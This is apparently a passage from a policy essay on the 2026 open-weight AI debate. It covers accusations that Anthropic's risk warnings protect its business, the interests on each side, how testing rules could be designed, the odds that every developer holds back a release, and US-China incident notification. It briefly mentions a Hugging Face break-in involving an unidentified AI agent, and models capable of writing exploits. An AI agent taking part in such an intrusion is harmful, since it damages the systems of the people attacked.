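The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports the accusation that Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, disparages open-weight models to protect its business from cheaper rivals. Kimi K3 had just come close to the performance of leading American models at a much lower price. In August the argument moved to podcasts and X. Fortune (2026) reported criticism from the investor Gavin Baker and from David Sacks, who accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

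This is worth taking seriously even if Amodei is sincere. Executives may honestly come to believe in dangers that justify rules in their favour. A company that already employs safety testers and lawyers can comply with a testing rule more easily than a new competitor can. Action against distillation would protect closed developers even more directly, because it would make their models harder to copy.

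The evidence about motives is mixed. Amodei opposed the ban on Chinese models, which he said would have protected American AI companies. His warnings have also done Anthropic some harm. A Financial Times analysis cited by Ars Technica found that about 5 in every 1,000 words of Anthropic's statements in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI, and critics accused the company of helping to bring the June restriction on itself. A firm that only wanted protection would probably have chosen its words more carefully. Amodei wrote on X that people were presenting a false choice between regulation and wide distribution of AI (Fortune, 2026).

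Supporters of open weights have commercial interests too. The State of AI points out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if they all use a few providers. Closed developers didn't necessarily give anything up by signing the letter. The Decoder reports a claim that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights after it signed, which would make its signature rather poor evidence of its views.

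Nearly everyone in the dispute stands to gain or lose money, so it is more useful to ask how a rule could limit the advantage it gives incumbents. Public institutes such as CAISI and AISI could test models at no charge to the developer. The rule could apply only above a threshold of measured hacking skill, which would exempt large but harmless models. The institutes could also publish how closed models perform with their filters off, so that a developer couldn't pass simply by withholding the weights.

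### One developer's restraint

A developer that holds back a model loses users and influence, while the public gets only a delay until another company publishes an equally capable one. No single government can solve this problem, even with a well-designed national rule.

The chance that every developer holds back falls quickly as the number of developers grows. Suppose each developer able to publish a model with a given offensive skill has a 90 percent chance of holding back for a year, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them hold back is 59 percent with five developers and 35 percent with ten. A joint rule that raised each of the ten to 98 percent would raise the chance that all ten hold back to 82 percent, so small improvements in compliance matter a lot.

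Developers influence each other's decisions about releasing model weights. Once one has published its weights, the rest can truthfully say that another release adds little risk. Restraint can also spread, as it may have done among Chinese developers in the autumn of 2026.

Countries face the same difficulty, because an American rule doesn't bind Z.ai and a Chinese rule doesn't bind a French or American developer. Restraint by one country still helps while most of the leading open-weight developers are based there. If China had stopped the publication of GLM-5.3, attackers would probably have waited longer for an open-weight model that writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview. The length of the delay would have depended on developers elsewhere, some of whom might have published sooner in response.

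Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to work and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear AI-made biological weapons. This argument is weaker for hacking, because no government benefits from a pandemic, but many break into foreign networks and want to keep doing so. They would probably resist a treaty that limited their own tools. A common rule about what companies may publish would restrict them less, since a state can give up public copies of a model while keeping private ones.

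The Associated Press reported in October that the United States and China were making progress on a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. This would help in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim spent days not knowing whose agent it was dealing with, but it wouldn't give anyone notice of an approaching release. For that, developers in both countries would have to tell maintainers about serious flaws some agreed time before publishing a model that can exploit them, which no government yet requires.
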